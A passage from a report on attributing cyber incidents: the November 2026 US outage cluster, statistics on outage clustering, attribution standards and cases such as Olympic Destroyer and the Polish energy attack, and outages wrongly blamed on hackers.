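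Andriani (2026) disputed this in *If it looks like a DDoS attack*, arguing that requests flooding the FAA's equipment until it failed met the textbook definition of a denial-of-service attack. He added that three such failures in five days, at Microsoft, the FAA and Chase, formed a pattern. He wrote that companies had good reason to call an attack a "technical issue", because an attack brings questions from regulators and investors. He disclosed in the article that he runs a company that sells DDoS testing.

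Andriani was right that "no indication" of an attack on the first day does not rule one out. But many things besides an attack can overload a network, including retrying phones and badly configured routers. The FAA's flood was 200 to 250 attempts a second, far fewer than a botnet can send, and it stopped when L3Harris blocked two of the network's own sites. In Microsoft's case, the extra connection attempts that Infoblox describes were a reaction to the outage, and a flood that caused the outage would have had to come before it. Infoblox's data might miss a flood sent straight to Microsoft's IP addresses, though, because they identify Exchange traffic partly by the names that users look up. Andriani also wrote that nobody had disclosed a root cause, but Lamanna had published Microsoft's the day before.

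Other sceptics doubted the explanations without suggesting an attack. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News on 24 November that "no one has fully explained anything". The FAA and L3Harris have since given fuller accounts, and Infoblox has published its check of Microsoft's account. No finding published by 5 December pointed to an attack on any of the seven organisations.

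### Was the cluster unusual?

In *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages*, the writer Michael Sellers (2026) tried to work out the odds of such a cluster. He listed eight outages in six days, the seven in the table plus one at Workday, a payroll company. He then searched the previous 90 days for significant failures at nationally important institutions and found at most two in any six-day period.

He tried to apply the same rules to both periods, but the two searches were not equally thorough. By mid-November, journalists were looking for outages everywhere. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, writes that a big outage puts people on edge, so minor ones that follow also become news. He recalls that an even longer Microsoft outage in September got much less attention, and Sellers's list for the previous 90 days does not include it.

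Downdetector's data do not depend on what journalists choose to cover, though news coverage may prompt more people to complain. In the seven days to 17 November, Downdetector received 6.4 million reports from the United States, about four times as many as in a typical week, according to *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026). Nearly 3.9 million of them were about Microsoft, and the remaining 2.5 million or so were 1.6 times a typical week's total. On 17 November Downdetector flagged problems at 67 American services, the most on any day of the year, compared with 16 on a typical day.

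Large outages were less exceptional. Downdetector counts an outage as large when one company gets more than 50,000 American reports in a day. There were four that week, and only two weeks in the past year had more. Walker gives the usual number as five in 30 days, or about 1.2 a week. To find the chance of a cluster, the earlier formula needs extending. If *m* events are expected in a window, the probability of exactly *n* is

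P(*n*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*n* / *n*!

where *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*. Adding up the probabilities for zero to three large outages and subtracting the total from 1 gives a 3% chance of four or more in a given week. That would happen once or twice a year. The past year had at least three such weeks, so large outages seem to bunch together somewhat more than independent events would. Over the past 30 days the total was about normal, because October had been quiet, and Downdetector's figures for the United States and Britain have been falling since about 2022. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's owner, Ookla, called the week "a bit of a coincidence".

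The same formula gives a more striking answer for Sellers's eight outages. The Uptime Institute's list has 122 publicly reported outages for 2025, which is an average of two in six days. Eight or more in a given six days would then have a probability of about 0.1%. If heightened attention doubled the number that get reported, the average would be four and the probability about 5%. The answer also changes a good deal with the number of outages counted:

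| Outages counted | Probability at the usual rate | If attention doubles the number reported |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 5% |
| 7 or more (without Workday) | 0.5% | 11% |
| 6 or more (also without Marriott) | 1.7% | 21% |

All these figures assume that outages are independent, that their rate is steady, and that Uptime would have counted the same events. The last assumption is doubtful. Uptime's list covers the whole world, so two in six days is too high for the United States alone, but it leaves out the smallest outages, possibly including Marriott's sign-in trouble.

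The figures also apply only to a six-day period chosen in advance, but people noticed this cluster before they asked about the odds. A year contains about 61 separate six-day periods, so even if each has only a 0.1% chance of eight or more outages, there is roughly a 6% chance that at least one of them will have that many. The chance is higher if the period can begin on any day.

### Chance, attack or a shared cause

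Even a 0.1% chance of seeing so many outages, assuming they were independent and happened at the usual rate, would not make an attack likely. Anything else that makes outages more frequent, or makes them cluster, would also explain the week.

According to the organisations, different systems failed in different ways, although a coordinated attack would explain the timing. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common. Finding the same malicious code, stolen password or compromised supplier at several of the organisations would suggest a common attacker, but nobody has reported such a finding.

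A single attack among the seven outages is harder to rule out. If each outage had a 3% chance of being an attack before considering the explanations given, and the chances were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one was. The detailed accounts from Microsoft and the FAA lower that estimate much more than the brief statements from United and Marriott do.

Hurried patching could be a shared cause that involves no attacker. AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities in recent months, and engineers are more likely to make mistakes when they have less time to prepare a fix. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Clayton said in an interview on 17 November that organisations were patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) stated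 that banks and the NSA had reportedly also linked the outages to rushed fixes. Cloudflare had already broken its own service in December 2025 while protecting customers from a new vulnerability.

Patching would also reconcile two official statements that seem to conflict, since outages with different technical causes could still have become more frequent for the same reason. But patching does not fit the two best-documented cases. Microsoft's account involves a bug from July, a change in traffic and missing capacity, and the FAA's contractor was replacing old copper lines as part of a long modernisation programme. Neither account includes an urgent security fix. Apple's internal update, the NSA's maintenance and the change that led to Chase's bug could each have included one, but none of the three organisations said so publicly.

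The number of reported outages cannot show whether hurried patching caused more outages or attention led to more being reported. If either effect doubled the average number reported, the probability of eight or more in six days would be 5%. If both did, the average would be eight, and a count at least that high would be slightly more likely than not. To separate the two effects, an analyst would need a measure that does not depend on news coverage, such as failed connections recorded by network monitors, and the dates on which the affected organisations installed security fixes. If patching caused the increase, outages should be unusually common in the hours after those fixes, including in weeks when outages aren't in the news.

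## The standards for naming an attacker

No evidence of an attack emerged from the American outages of November 2026, so investigators had no attacker to identify. When there is an attacker, investigators can use several models and standards that governments, companies and scholars have published, but not everyone who names attackers follows them.

### From technical traces to a culprit

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. On the tactical level, specialists ask how the attackers got in and what their software did. On the operational level, analysts work out how the operation fits together and what kind of attacker could have run it. On the strategic level, officials ask who is responsible, why they did it and how to respond. The paper treats communicating the result as a further task, because publication can prompt the attackers to change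 their behaviour and other researchers to find new evidence.

Attribution usually becomes less certain as analysts move from tactical questions to strategic ones. How an attacker got in leaves traces on a computer, but analysts have to infer the motive, and even a great deal of technical detail may not help. Sometimes political tension or a tip from a spy, rather than a technical trace, leads them to look for an intrusion that no alarm has detected. The quality of the result depends on the investigators' resources, the time they have and the attacker's skill.

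The Diamond Model, which Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz published in 2013, organises the technical evidence by describing each step of an intrusion with four features: the adversary, the capability they use, such as malware, the infrastructure they use it over, such as a rented server, and the victim. Investigators use the features they know to find the others. Malware on a victim's computer may contain the address of a server, and that server's records may lead to other victims, whose identities suggest who would want to attack them. Steps that share enough features form a cluster of activity, which is probably the work of a single group.

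Security companies usually name a cluster of similar activity long before they name a government. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a continuum of cyber threat attribution* places these judgements on a scale from grouping similar behaviour to identifying the responsible party. Each company invents its own names, and these match only roughly because the companies have different customers and therefore see different attacks. Cisco's Static Tundra, for example, is roughly CrowdStrike's Berserk Bear and Microsoft's Ghost Blizzard. NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026), which intelligence and security agencies from a dozen other countries co-signed, lists six such names for one Russian unit and warns that they may not correspond exactly to the agencies' own groupings. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019) adds that a company's incentives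 shape its reports, which it often sells by subscription to customers who want someone to blame.

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a short guide to cyber attribution in 2018. The office advises analysts to look at the attackers' habits (their tradecraft), infrastructure, malware and intent, as well as information from outside sources such as security companies. It considers habits the most important because they are harder to change than tools. It also recommends looking for human error. Rid and Buchanan similarly found that the most convincing published evidence usually came from an attacker's mistake.

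### Confidence levels

The American guide defines three levels of confidence. High confidence means the evidence is beyond reasonable doubt and leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, with only circumstantial cases for the alternatives. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points one way but there are significant gaps.

These definitions mix the quality of the evidence with the probability of the conclusion. An analyst can have excellent evidence that two suspects are equally likely, in which case she should be highly confident in a 50% estimate. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for all American intelligence analysis, keeps the two apart: it forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. (How readers interpret words such as "likely" is a separate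 problem.)

The directive also requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainties, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and say when a judgement has changed. They must not let political preferences shape the result. None of this requires secret information, so an outside analyst can follow the same rules.

Governments often omit such details when they publicly accuse another state. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some official attributions mentioned evidence and few gave a level of confidence or likelihood. Rid and Buchanan argue for publishing more, because details make an accusation more credible, let others improve on it and help potential victims defend themselves. They accept that publishing details can also expose intelligence sources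 and methods.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware began wiping the organisers' computers. The official website went down, Wi-Fi failed and some spectators couldn't print their tickets. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer and soon found similarities to tools that North Korean and Chinese groups had used.

The best clue pointing to North Korea was in the Rich header, a hidden block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to the files they produce. It records which versions of the tools a programmer used, so it can help link files to the same author. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group.

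In March 2018 the security company Kaspersky showed that the header was a forgery. The header indicated that the programmer had used Visual C++ 6, released in 1998, but the code came from a 2010 version. Kaspersky concluded that someone had copied the header from the Lazarus malware. This was a false flag, meaning evidence planted to make an attack look like someone else's work.

The forgery also shows how a rare match can mislead. Suppose every Lazarus attack would contain the header, and only one file in a million would match it exactly by chance. If nobody forged the header, the match would be a million times more likely if Lazarus was responsible than if another attacker was. But if 5% of other attackers would copy it, the match is only about 20 times more likely (1 / 0.05). An analyst who had considered Lazarus and other attackers equally likely should then be about 95% sure of Lazarus,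 or only 83% sure if 20% of the others would copy the header. When a clue is easy to copy, the rate of forgery matters far more than the rate of chance matches.

Exposing the forgery removed a reason to blame North Korea but did not identify the real attacker. In October 2020 the US Department of Justice published an indictment of six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for this and other attacks. Security companies call this unit Sandworm. The indictment alleged that the officers had imitated Lazarus's code.

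A false flag can help an attacker even if intelligence services recognize it. According to The Cipher Brief, the aim may be to make the public doubt the attribution, which weakens political support for a response. Intelligence services can use information besides the malware, but much of the public cannot check that information.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms. They also tried to wipe computers at a manufacturing company and at a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, and security software blocked the malware at the heating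 plant.

The evidence of intent was very strong. The Slovak company ESET, whose software blocked the malware, named it DynoWiper. ESET found that the attackers had tried one version, modified the code, tried again, then rebuilt it once more less than an hour later, which faulty software does not do by itself.

Investigators agreed the attack was deliberate but linked it to different groups. ESET (2026) attributed it to Sandworm on 23 January, then a week later limited that attribution to the data-wiping. In *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, Dragos, an American industrial security company that was helping with the response, named ELECTRUM, a group it tracks that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska matched the attackers' infrastructure to that of Static Tundra, which American agencies connect to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. In July,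 the UK government made its own accusation in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, as did the European Union in *Cyber / Russia*.

| Who made the judgement | Date in 2026 | Group or agency | What the judgement covered | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESET | 23 January | Sandworm | The attack | Medium |
| Dragos | January | ELECTRUM | The attack | Moderate |
| ESET | 30 January | Sandworm | The data-wiping only | Medium |
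| CERT Polska | 30 January | An infrastructure overlap with Static Tundra | Break-in, data theft, tunnels for deploying the malware, and damage to a server's disks | None |
| UK with EU member states | 13 July | FSB Centre 16 | The attack on the energy grid | None |

The analysts differed partly because they relied on different evidence. ESET compared DynoWiper with ZOV, a wiper it attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. Both skip certain folders and treat large and small files differently. Attackers spread both through Group Policy, a Windows system for managing an organisation's computers centrally. ESET added that Sandworm often attacks energy companies, and that ESET knew of no other recently active group that had used wipers in the European Union. It also noted that Sandworm had usually spied on Polish companies or disguised its attacks there as ransomware, which counts against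 attributing this attack to the group.

CERT Polska also examined the malware and found that DynoWiper resembled known families of wipers too weakly to be linked to them. The script that spread it used one of Sandworm's techniques but none of Sandworm's code. The attackers used another wiper at the manufacturing company, and a large language model had probably written most of it. CERT Polska concluded that this wiper had no distinctive features, which made it useless for attribution. If attackers increasingly generate their code this way, comparisons of programming style will become less informative.

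CERT Polska gave more weight to the infrastructure. It traced compromised servers and Cisco routers, then used commercial records of network traffic to find related devices. Communication between these devices largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had described for Static Tundra. But this was the first destructive attack publicly attributed to that cluster, which is a reason to doubt the match. It also weakens ESET's argument, which relied on the lack of other groups using wipers, because a group can start using them.

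The location of a server was much less helpful. The attackers used one belonging to a children's programming school in Vladivostok, but its Russian address was weak evidence against Russia because ESET thought the attackers had probably broken into that server as well.

More than one group may have taken part. ESET couldn't see how the attackers first got in, and it suggested that another group might have gained access and handed it to Sandworm, as ESET had seen happen in Ukraine in 2025. CERT Polska's findings make a simple handover less likely, because the infrastructure it linked to Static Tundra also carried the wiping malware. The findings don't rule out cooperation, and CERT Polska said it could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* therefore slightly overstates CERT Polska's position when it says that the agency disputed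 the Sandworm attribution.

The July statements support CERT Polska's identification. Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services* reports that Britain gave Static Tundra as another name for Centre 16. The governments may have had intelligence that the companies lacked, but neither statement presented evidence for the identification or gave a confidence level. Britain also said the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people, whereas CERT Polska had described a threat to their heating. Russia denies carrying out such attacks.

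For anyone who wanted to know only whether Russia was behind the attack, the disagreement mattered less than it seemed. Both suspected groups belong to Russian intelligence, whereas the case against the neighbouring state in the earlier bank example depended on one criminal group. Suppose that in February an analyst put the chance that the FSB had acted alone at 50%, the GRU alone at 35%, both together at 5%, and neither at 10%. She would have been 90% sure that Russian intelligence was involved, but only 55% sure that the FSB was.

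CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, added a case that had almost been missed. A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, lost a steam turbine at around seven on the morning of 29 December. Contractors were working there, so the operator assumed they had made a mistake. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and investigated this failure as a possible cyberattack too.

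The investigation took more than three months. The attackers had damaged the controller they used to enter the plant's network, and staff had unknowingly erased other logs while restoring equipment. Analysts eventually recovered login records from a cellular router at a wind farm, whose software had kept a list of events even after the attackers reset it. Together with logs from the mobile operator, these records showed that the attackers had reached the plant from the wind farm through a private mobile network that the grid company used, but the follow-up analysis does not name them.

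### What states owe each other before an accusation

International law has no rule on how much evidence a government needs before it publicly names another state. In 2015, a United Nations expert group adopted a voluntary norm that states should "consider all relevant information" about an incident, including its wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the consequences. The group also agreed that accusations should be substantiated, and that tracing an attack to a country's territory or equipment may not be enough to blame its government.

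Courts are stricter. The International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges against a state. But governments rarely take cyberattacks to that court, and Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law did not oblige a state to publish its evidence. Eichensehr (2020), a legal scholar, argues that international law should require public accusations against a state to include enough evidence for others to check or corroborate them. Her standard would allow a government to protect some sources but would have required more evidence than the July statements provided.

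If a government agency carries out an attack, the state is responsible, even if the agency exceeded its orders. The rules are harder to apply to private hackers. The UN's International Law Commission (2001) wrote that a state is responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In a 1986 case about rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operation, so money, weapons and training alone were not enough. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted "overall control" of an organised armed group, but the International Court rejected that looser test for state responsibility in 2007. A state can also become responsible for an act by adopting it as its own.

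The European Union's July statement uses similar legal language, describing some criminals, hacktivists and companies as operating under Russia's "instructions, direction or control". It also mentions groups described only as "linked to Russia". Evidence of a link would not meet the court's test without evidence that Russia directed the attack.

### Should an independent body decide?

Microsoft and some researchers have proposed an independent organisation to investigate attacks and publish its findings. Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, points out that attribution has no internationally recognised forensic process, and that accusations often rest on limited evidence and on reputation. A body that used the same method and confidence scale for every attack would make findings easier to compare. It could also be more believable than a government accusing its rival or a company selling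 security products.

The main difficulty is access to evidence. In Poland, investigators needed damaged equipment, a mobile operator's logs and commercial traffic data. An international body could examine such material only if the victim's government and companies agreed to share it. Rid and Buchanan argue that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with great certainty, and states will seldom give their best intelligence to a body with members from rival countries. If the body relied on whatever they chose to share, its findings would reflect their biases. An accused state could also reject the result, as Russia has done with findings from the international chemical weapons inspectorate.

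An independent review of published evidence is easier to justify than a world court for cyberattacks. Reviewers could check whether the published evidence supports the stated confidence without seeing all the secret evidence. Joint attributions by several governments are a weaker substitute, because the governments may all rely on the same intelligence.

### Does naming attackers deter them?

Lin argues that attackers can never be sure of staying hidden and that this risk makes deterrence possible. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, notes that a lot of significant cyber activity has been attributed, contrary to conventional wisdom. Governments that name attackers often also hope to impose costs on them. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says that the July accusation and sanctions significantly raised the costs of Russia's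 behaviour.

Exposure can interrupt an operation. Rid and Buchanan report that the operators of Careto, a spying campaign, began dismantling it within an hour of Kaspersky's report in 2014. After Mandiant exposed a Chinese army unit in 2013, the unit's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for nearly 160. But another group moved its servers to Hong Kong and carried on. Rid and Buchanan warned that attackers might stop fearing exposure if it had no serious consequences.

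Sandworm's record supports that warning. ESET investigated more than ten destructive incidents in 2025 that it attributes to Sandworm, five years after the United States indicted the group's alleged members. Naming and indicting them did not stop the group, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave it much stronger reasons to attack, and nobody knows what it would have done without the indictment.

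There is even less evidence that speed helps. Technical details can be published quickly to help other companies protect themselves without naming anyone, but naming a culprit quickly gives investigators less time to find mistakes. ESET narrowed its claim after one week, and it took months to understand what happened at the second Polish heating plant. If deterrence depends on attackers believing that accusations are accurate and have consequences, a correct attribution made months later may be more useful than a doubtful early one.

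### What an analyst with public telemetry can do

An outside analyst can meet most of the standards for presenting a judgement but can obtain little of the evidence for naming an attacker.

| Requirement | With public telemetry alone |
|---|---|
| Find the attackers' malware and habits | No; she needs files and logs from the victim |
| Trace their infrastructure | Rarely; she can see who announces an address but not who used the machine |
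| Establish who directed them | No |
| Weigh all relevant information, as the UN norm asks | No |
| Separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives | Yes |
| State confidence, gaps and changes of mind | Yes |

She can do more with published investigations. CERT Polska has put its malware samples online, so she could compare the code herself, and she could check whether the companies' conclusions follow from the evidence they describe. This would be open-source intelligence in the wider sense, and she would depend on people who had access to the victims' systems. Internet measurements would have given her little reason to suspect anything on 29 December 2025, because the wind and solar farms kept generating electricity and no customers lost their heating.

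## Faults wrongly blamed on attackers

In each case below, somebody blamed an attacker, but the evidence later pointed to an ordinary fault or to no failure at all. Most of the facts come from official inquiries and operators' post-mortems. The cases show how the mistakes began and how long they took to correct, but not how common such mistakes are, because investigators look into famous mistakes more often than obscure ones.

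### The Illinois water pump (2011)

In late 2011 a pump burned out at the Curran-Gardner Public Water District, near Springfield, Illinois. The computer system controlling it had been behaving oddly, and somebody had logged in from a Russian internet address. On 10 November the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center circulated a note titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", which alleged that an intruder using that address had made the system switch on and off until the pump failed.

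Joe Weiss, a consultant on the security of industrial equipment, summarised the note on his blog, and the press reported it. A real attack would have been the first of its kind on American infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *DHS Finds No Evidence Hackers Penetrated Illinois Water Plant* (2011). Krebs on Security (2011) reported that Weiss criticised federal agencies for failing to alert others, while the Department of Homeland Security said it had no credible, corroborated data showing a threat.

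ICS-CERT, the federal emergency team for industrial control systems, learned of the note on 16 November. It examined a log file and found no support for the claim, so it sent a team to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more records. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published on 23 November, found no evidence of an intrusion, stolen passwords or malicious traffic from Russia. It described the state centre's information as "raw, unconfirmed data".

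The failure of a water pump in Illinois was wrongly blamed on Russian hackers. The login from Russia was legitimate and came from a contractor who had checked the system while on holiday there, months before the pump failed. "I could have straightened it up with just one phone call," he told Wired, as quoted in Datamation's *Illinois Water Pump Problems Weren’t Caused by Russian Hackers* (2011).

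The official correction came 13 days after the note. No customer lost water, but a federal team had to visit the plant, and the public learned the name of the utility, which ICS-CERT normally keeps confidential. ICS-CERT rejected the claim of an intrusion before anyone knew why the pump had failed. Wired later concluded that the pump had worn out. According to Schneier on Security's *Hack Against SCADA System*, Weiss was shocked that the state centre had published its note without checking it. If federal agencies had passed the note on to other utilities, they would have spread a false report.

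### Burlington Electric (2016)

In December 2016 federal officials sent companies in 16 sectors malware code and internet addresses associated with Russian hackers. An employee of Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, then checked his Yahoo email on a company laptop, and the laptop connected to a suspicious address. The utility reported this to the federal government, and someone in the government apparently told the press, according to Fortune (2017).

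On 30 December the Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid through a utility in Vermont. The Hill's *Washington Post corrects story on Vermont utility breach* notes that the story cited anonymous senior officials and appeared a day after the United States announced new sanctions on Russia. But no part of the grid had failed, and the laptop involved was not connected to it.

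The utility denied the story, and the Post corrected it in two stages. It first added an editor's note that withdrew the claim about the grid but still described the laptop as hacked. iMediaEthics reproduced the note in *U.S. Electric Grid not penetrated by Russian hackers, WashPost posts Editor's note*. The new headline still blamed a "Russian operation". The following week, the Post reported that the suspicious activity might have had nothing to do with Russian hackers, according to South China Morning Post's *Malware found on US energy company laptop*.

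Correcting the story took only days, but anyone who read just the first correction would still have believed that Russians had broken into the utility. The error directly harmed Burlington Electric, whose managers spent much of a holiday weekend dealing with what Connecticut Public (2017) called a "public relations disaster".

### The FCC's comment system (2017)

On 7 May 2017 the comedian John Oliver urged his television viewers to write to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, to oppose its plan to repeal its net neutrality rules. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. After the show aired, the FCC's online comment system became hard to use.

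David Bray, the FCC's chief information officer, blamed several DDoS attacks. He described them as "deliberate attempts by external actors" to flood the system, according to Free Press' *FCC Inspector General Report Shows Chairman Pai's Office Misled Public*. He also said the senders had not been trying to file comments. In June the chairman, Ajit Pai, wrote to two senators that a "cyber-based attack" had disrupted the system. The answers sent with his letter blamed automated programs running in the cloud.

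The FCC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, rejected this account in August 2018. PC Gamer's *The DDoS attacks reported by the FCC last year didn't actually happen* (2018) quotes the finding that the likely causes were flaws in the system's design and a surge of visitors using links the show provided. Investigators couldn't entirely rule out a small attack, but the unusual activity they found was tiny compared with the viewers' traffic, and they did not believe it had measurably affected the service.

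The FCC's conduct also counted against the claim. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Internal Report Proving the FCC Made Up a Cyberattack* reports that staff had prepared none of the documents the FCC's procedures required after a security incident. They had not classified the event internally as an attack or referred it to the Department of Homeland Security. An adviser had objected to Bray's public wording, and a security contractor who was in a position to assess the traffic thought most of it was a surge of real visitors. A friend speaking for Bray said the investigators had never contacted Bray, a weakness in the inquiry, since he could have explained what analysis he relied on.

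The correction took 15 months. By then the FCC had misinformed Congress, and the inspector general had referred the matter to prosecutors, who declined to bring charges. The inspector general also found that the agency had blamed a crime instead of properly trying to understand the system's weaknesses. Some FCC managers had known that the show might cover the subject but had not warned the technical staff, who might otherwise have prepared for the extra traffic.

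### T-Mobile (2020)

On 15 June 2020, many T-Mobile customers in the United States couldn't make calls or send texts. Downdetector received more than 112,000 reports about four mobile carriers, over 100,000 of them about T-Mobile. People also reported trouble with Instagram, Twitch and other services.

@YourAnonCentral, a Twitter account with 6.5 million followers that used the name of the hacker collective Anonymous, announced that the United States was under "a major DDoS attack". Its evidence was a screenshot of the Digital Attack Map, a website that draws coloured lines between countries. *Anonymous tweets ‘DDoS’, everyone freaks out* (Jennings, 2020) quotes a later post speculating that the attacker might be China, because of worsening relations between North and South Korea. *What Happened Yesterday with T-Mobile?* (Hive Systems, 2020) reproduces a tweet in which Congressman Ted Lieu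 treated "this DDoS attack" as a fact and used it to criticise President Trump's cybersecurity policy.

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, disputed the claim of an attack about six hours into the outage. He pointed out that traffic to the other supposedly affected services was normal. Large attacks also raise traffic at the major internet exchanges, where networks meet to swap traffic, and no such rise had occurred. Forrester's *T-Mobile’s Object Lesson For The DDoS Initiate* (2020) added that an attack big enough to disable several carriers would have set off alarms across the internet, as Mirai had in 2016.

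The day after the outage, T-Mobile blamed a failed fibre circuit and an overload, but the full explanation came four months later in the FCC's *June 15, 2020 T-Mobile Network Outage Report* (2020). The network gave each internal link a weight and sent traffic along the path with the lowest total. While installing new routers, T-Mobile had set the weights too low on the links to one existing router. When a fibre link failed at 12:33 p.m. Eastern time, traffic moved to that router, which couldn't handle it, and the Atlanta area lost its connection to the network.

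The link recovered after 12 minutes, but by then phones in Atlanta were trying to register with the calling system again. A software bug kept sending each phone back to the last server it had used, which was unavailable, and the repeated attempts overloaded the system. T-Mobile's engineers thought the fibre link was still causing the trouble and shut it down, which cut Atlanta off again. They realised their mistake almost at once, but their remote controls relied on the link they had just shut down, and restoring it took an hour. At about 3 p.m. the overload spread across the country.

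The FCC estimated that at least 41% of calls on T-Mobile's network failed during the outage, including 23,621 calls to the emergency number. T-Mobile paid $19.5 million to settle the FCC's investigation of the outage (Thorbecke, 2021, *T-Mobile to pay nearly $20 million after outage*). There is no comparable figure for the rumour. T-Mobile helped the rumour by saying little. It first publicly confirmed a problem at 4:18 p.m., almost four hours after the link failed, and mentioned only a "voice and data issue". One customer thought his phone was broken and bought a new one.

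Some of the people who correctly rejected the attack story were wrong about the fault. Jennings suggested a BGP mistake, Forrester's analyst thought the likely cause was DNS or an expired certificate, and a commenter Jennings quoted blamed T-Mobile's merger with Sprint. The error was in T-Mobile's internal routing and did not involve BGP, and T-Mobile said the outage had nothing to do with the merger. Prince's data were good evidence against a huge flood of traffic but could not show which component had failed.

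When AT&T's mobile network failed across the United States on 22 February 2024, many people again suspected an attack. This time officials said they were investigating but did not confirm the suspicion, so no government agency had to withdraw an accusation later. AT&T said that evening that it had made a mistake while expanding its network, and an FCC report in July traced the outage to misconfigured equipment.

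### The Iberian blackout (2025)

Shortly after half past twelve on 28 April 2025, Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation within five seconds, some 60% of the country's demand. Juan Manuel Moreno, president of the Andalusian regional government, said that "a blackout of this magnitude can only be due to a cyberattack". Finch (2025), in *A blackout of this magnitude can only be caused by a cyberattack*, reports that Moreno was relying on his region's cybersecurity centre and had no support from national agencies. Portugal's cybersecurity centre said it had no evidence of an attack, and its Spanish counterpart confirmed only that it was investigating.

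The next day, José Luis Calama, a judge at Spain's National Court (Audiencia Nacional), opened an inquiry into possible cyberterrorism, although the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had already ruled out an attack (Ara, *The National Court will investigate the blackout*, 2025). His order cited earlier cyberattacks on Ukrainian electricity companies (Audiencia Nacional, 2025). The inquiry was more defensible than Moreno's statement because Calama treated an attack as one possibility and asked for technical reports.

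Reversemode's *Spain's blackout* (2025), a security researcher's analysis from the day after, considered three ways to attack the grid: disabling many power stations at once, hitting carefully chosen substations, or planting malware in the national control centre. All three would have been very difficult, and the attacks in Ukraine had blacked out only parts of the country. The researcher first called a simultaneous attack on power stations "extremely unlikely". A month later he changed this to "unlikely but feasible", after finding hundreds of Spanish renewable energy systems exposed on the internet, some with default passwords. This suggested that an attack would be easier than he had thought, but it was not evidence that one had happened.

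In mid-May the energy minister, Sara Aagesen, told parliament that investigators had found no sign of a cyberattack on the grid operator, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Spain says no cyberattack on grid operator during blackout*. Her statement did not cover the privately owned solar and wind farms that worried Reversemode. In October the chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing in its findings indicated a cyberattack, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Calama closed his inquiry in January 2026 after finding not even a minimal sign of terrorist sabotage in the technical reports he had requested, according to El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025*.

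An automatic English translation of Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026) wrongly states in its subheading that the judge found the events to be based on "an act of computer terrorism". The judge had just rejected that claim, and anyone who quoted only the subheading would repeat it.

The final expert report, in March 2026, explained how the grid could fail without an attacker. The problem was high voltage. Operators keep voltage down partly by having power stations and other equipment absorb reactive power, which moves back and forth along the lines without doing useful work. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, describes how several parts of this system fell short together:

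- Operators had calmed earlier oscillations by steps that also reduced the flow on some lines, which raised their voltage.
- Many solar and wind farms absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output and did not respond to changes in voltage.
- Conventional power stations did not control voltage effectively.
- Staff had to connect the devices that absorb extra reactive power by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32.

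At 12:32:57 a transformer disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation in Granada. The disconnected equipment had also been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later Badajoz lost 727 megawatts, and a second after that several provinces lost another 928. Each loss raised the voltage further, which made more generators disconnect to prevent damage. By 12:33:21 Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. The grid's automatic defences cut off some customers, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

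The first three losses came to about 2 gigawatts, less than a seventh of the 15 lost in total. A chain reaction turned that small loss into a national blackout so large that Moreno had assumed only an attack could cause it.

The government took 16 days to report that it had found no attack on the operator, the court took more than eight months to close its case, and the experts took almost 11 months to publish the causes. The attack theory led to a criminal inquiry that lasted most of a year, though a government that had lost its whole grid might reasonably have wanted an inquiry even without that theory.

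### Cloudflare's engineers (2025)

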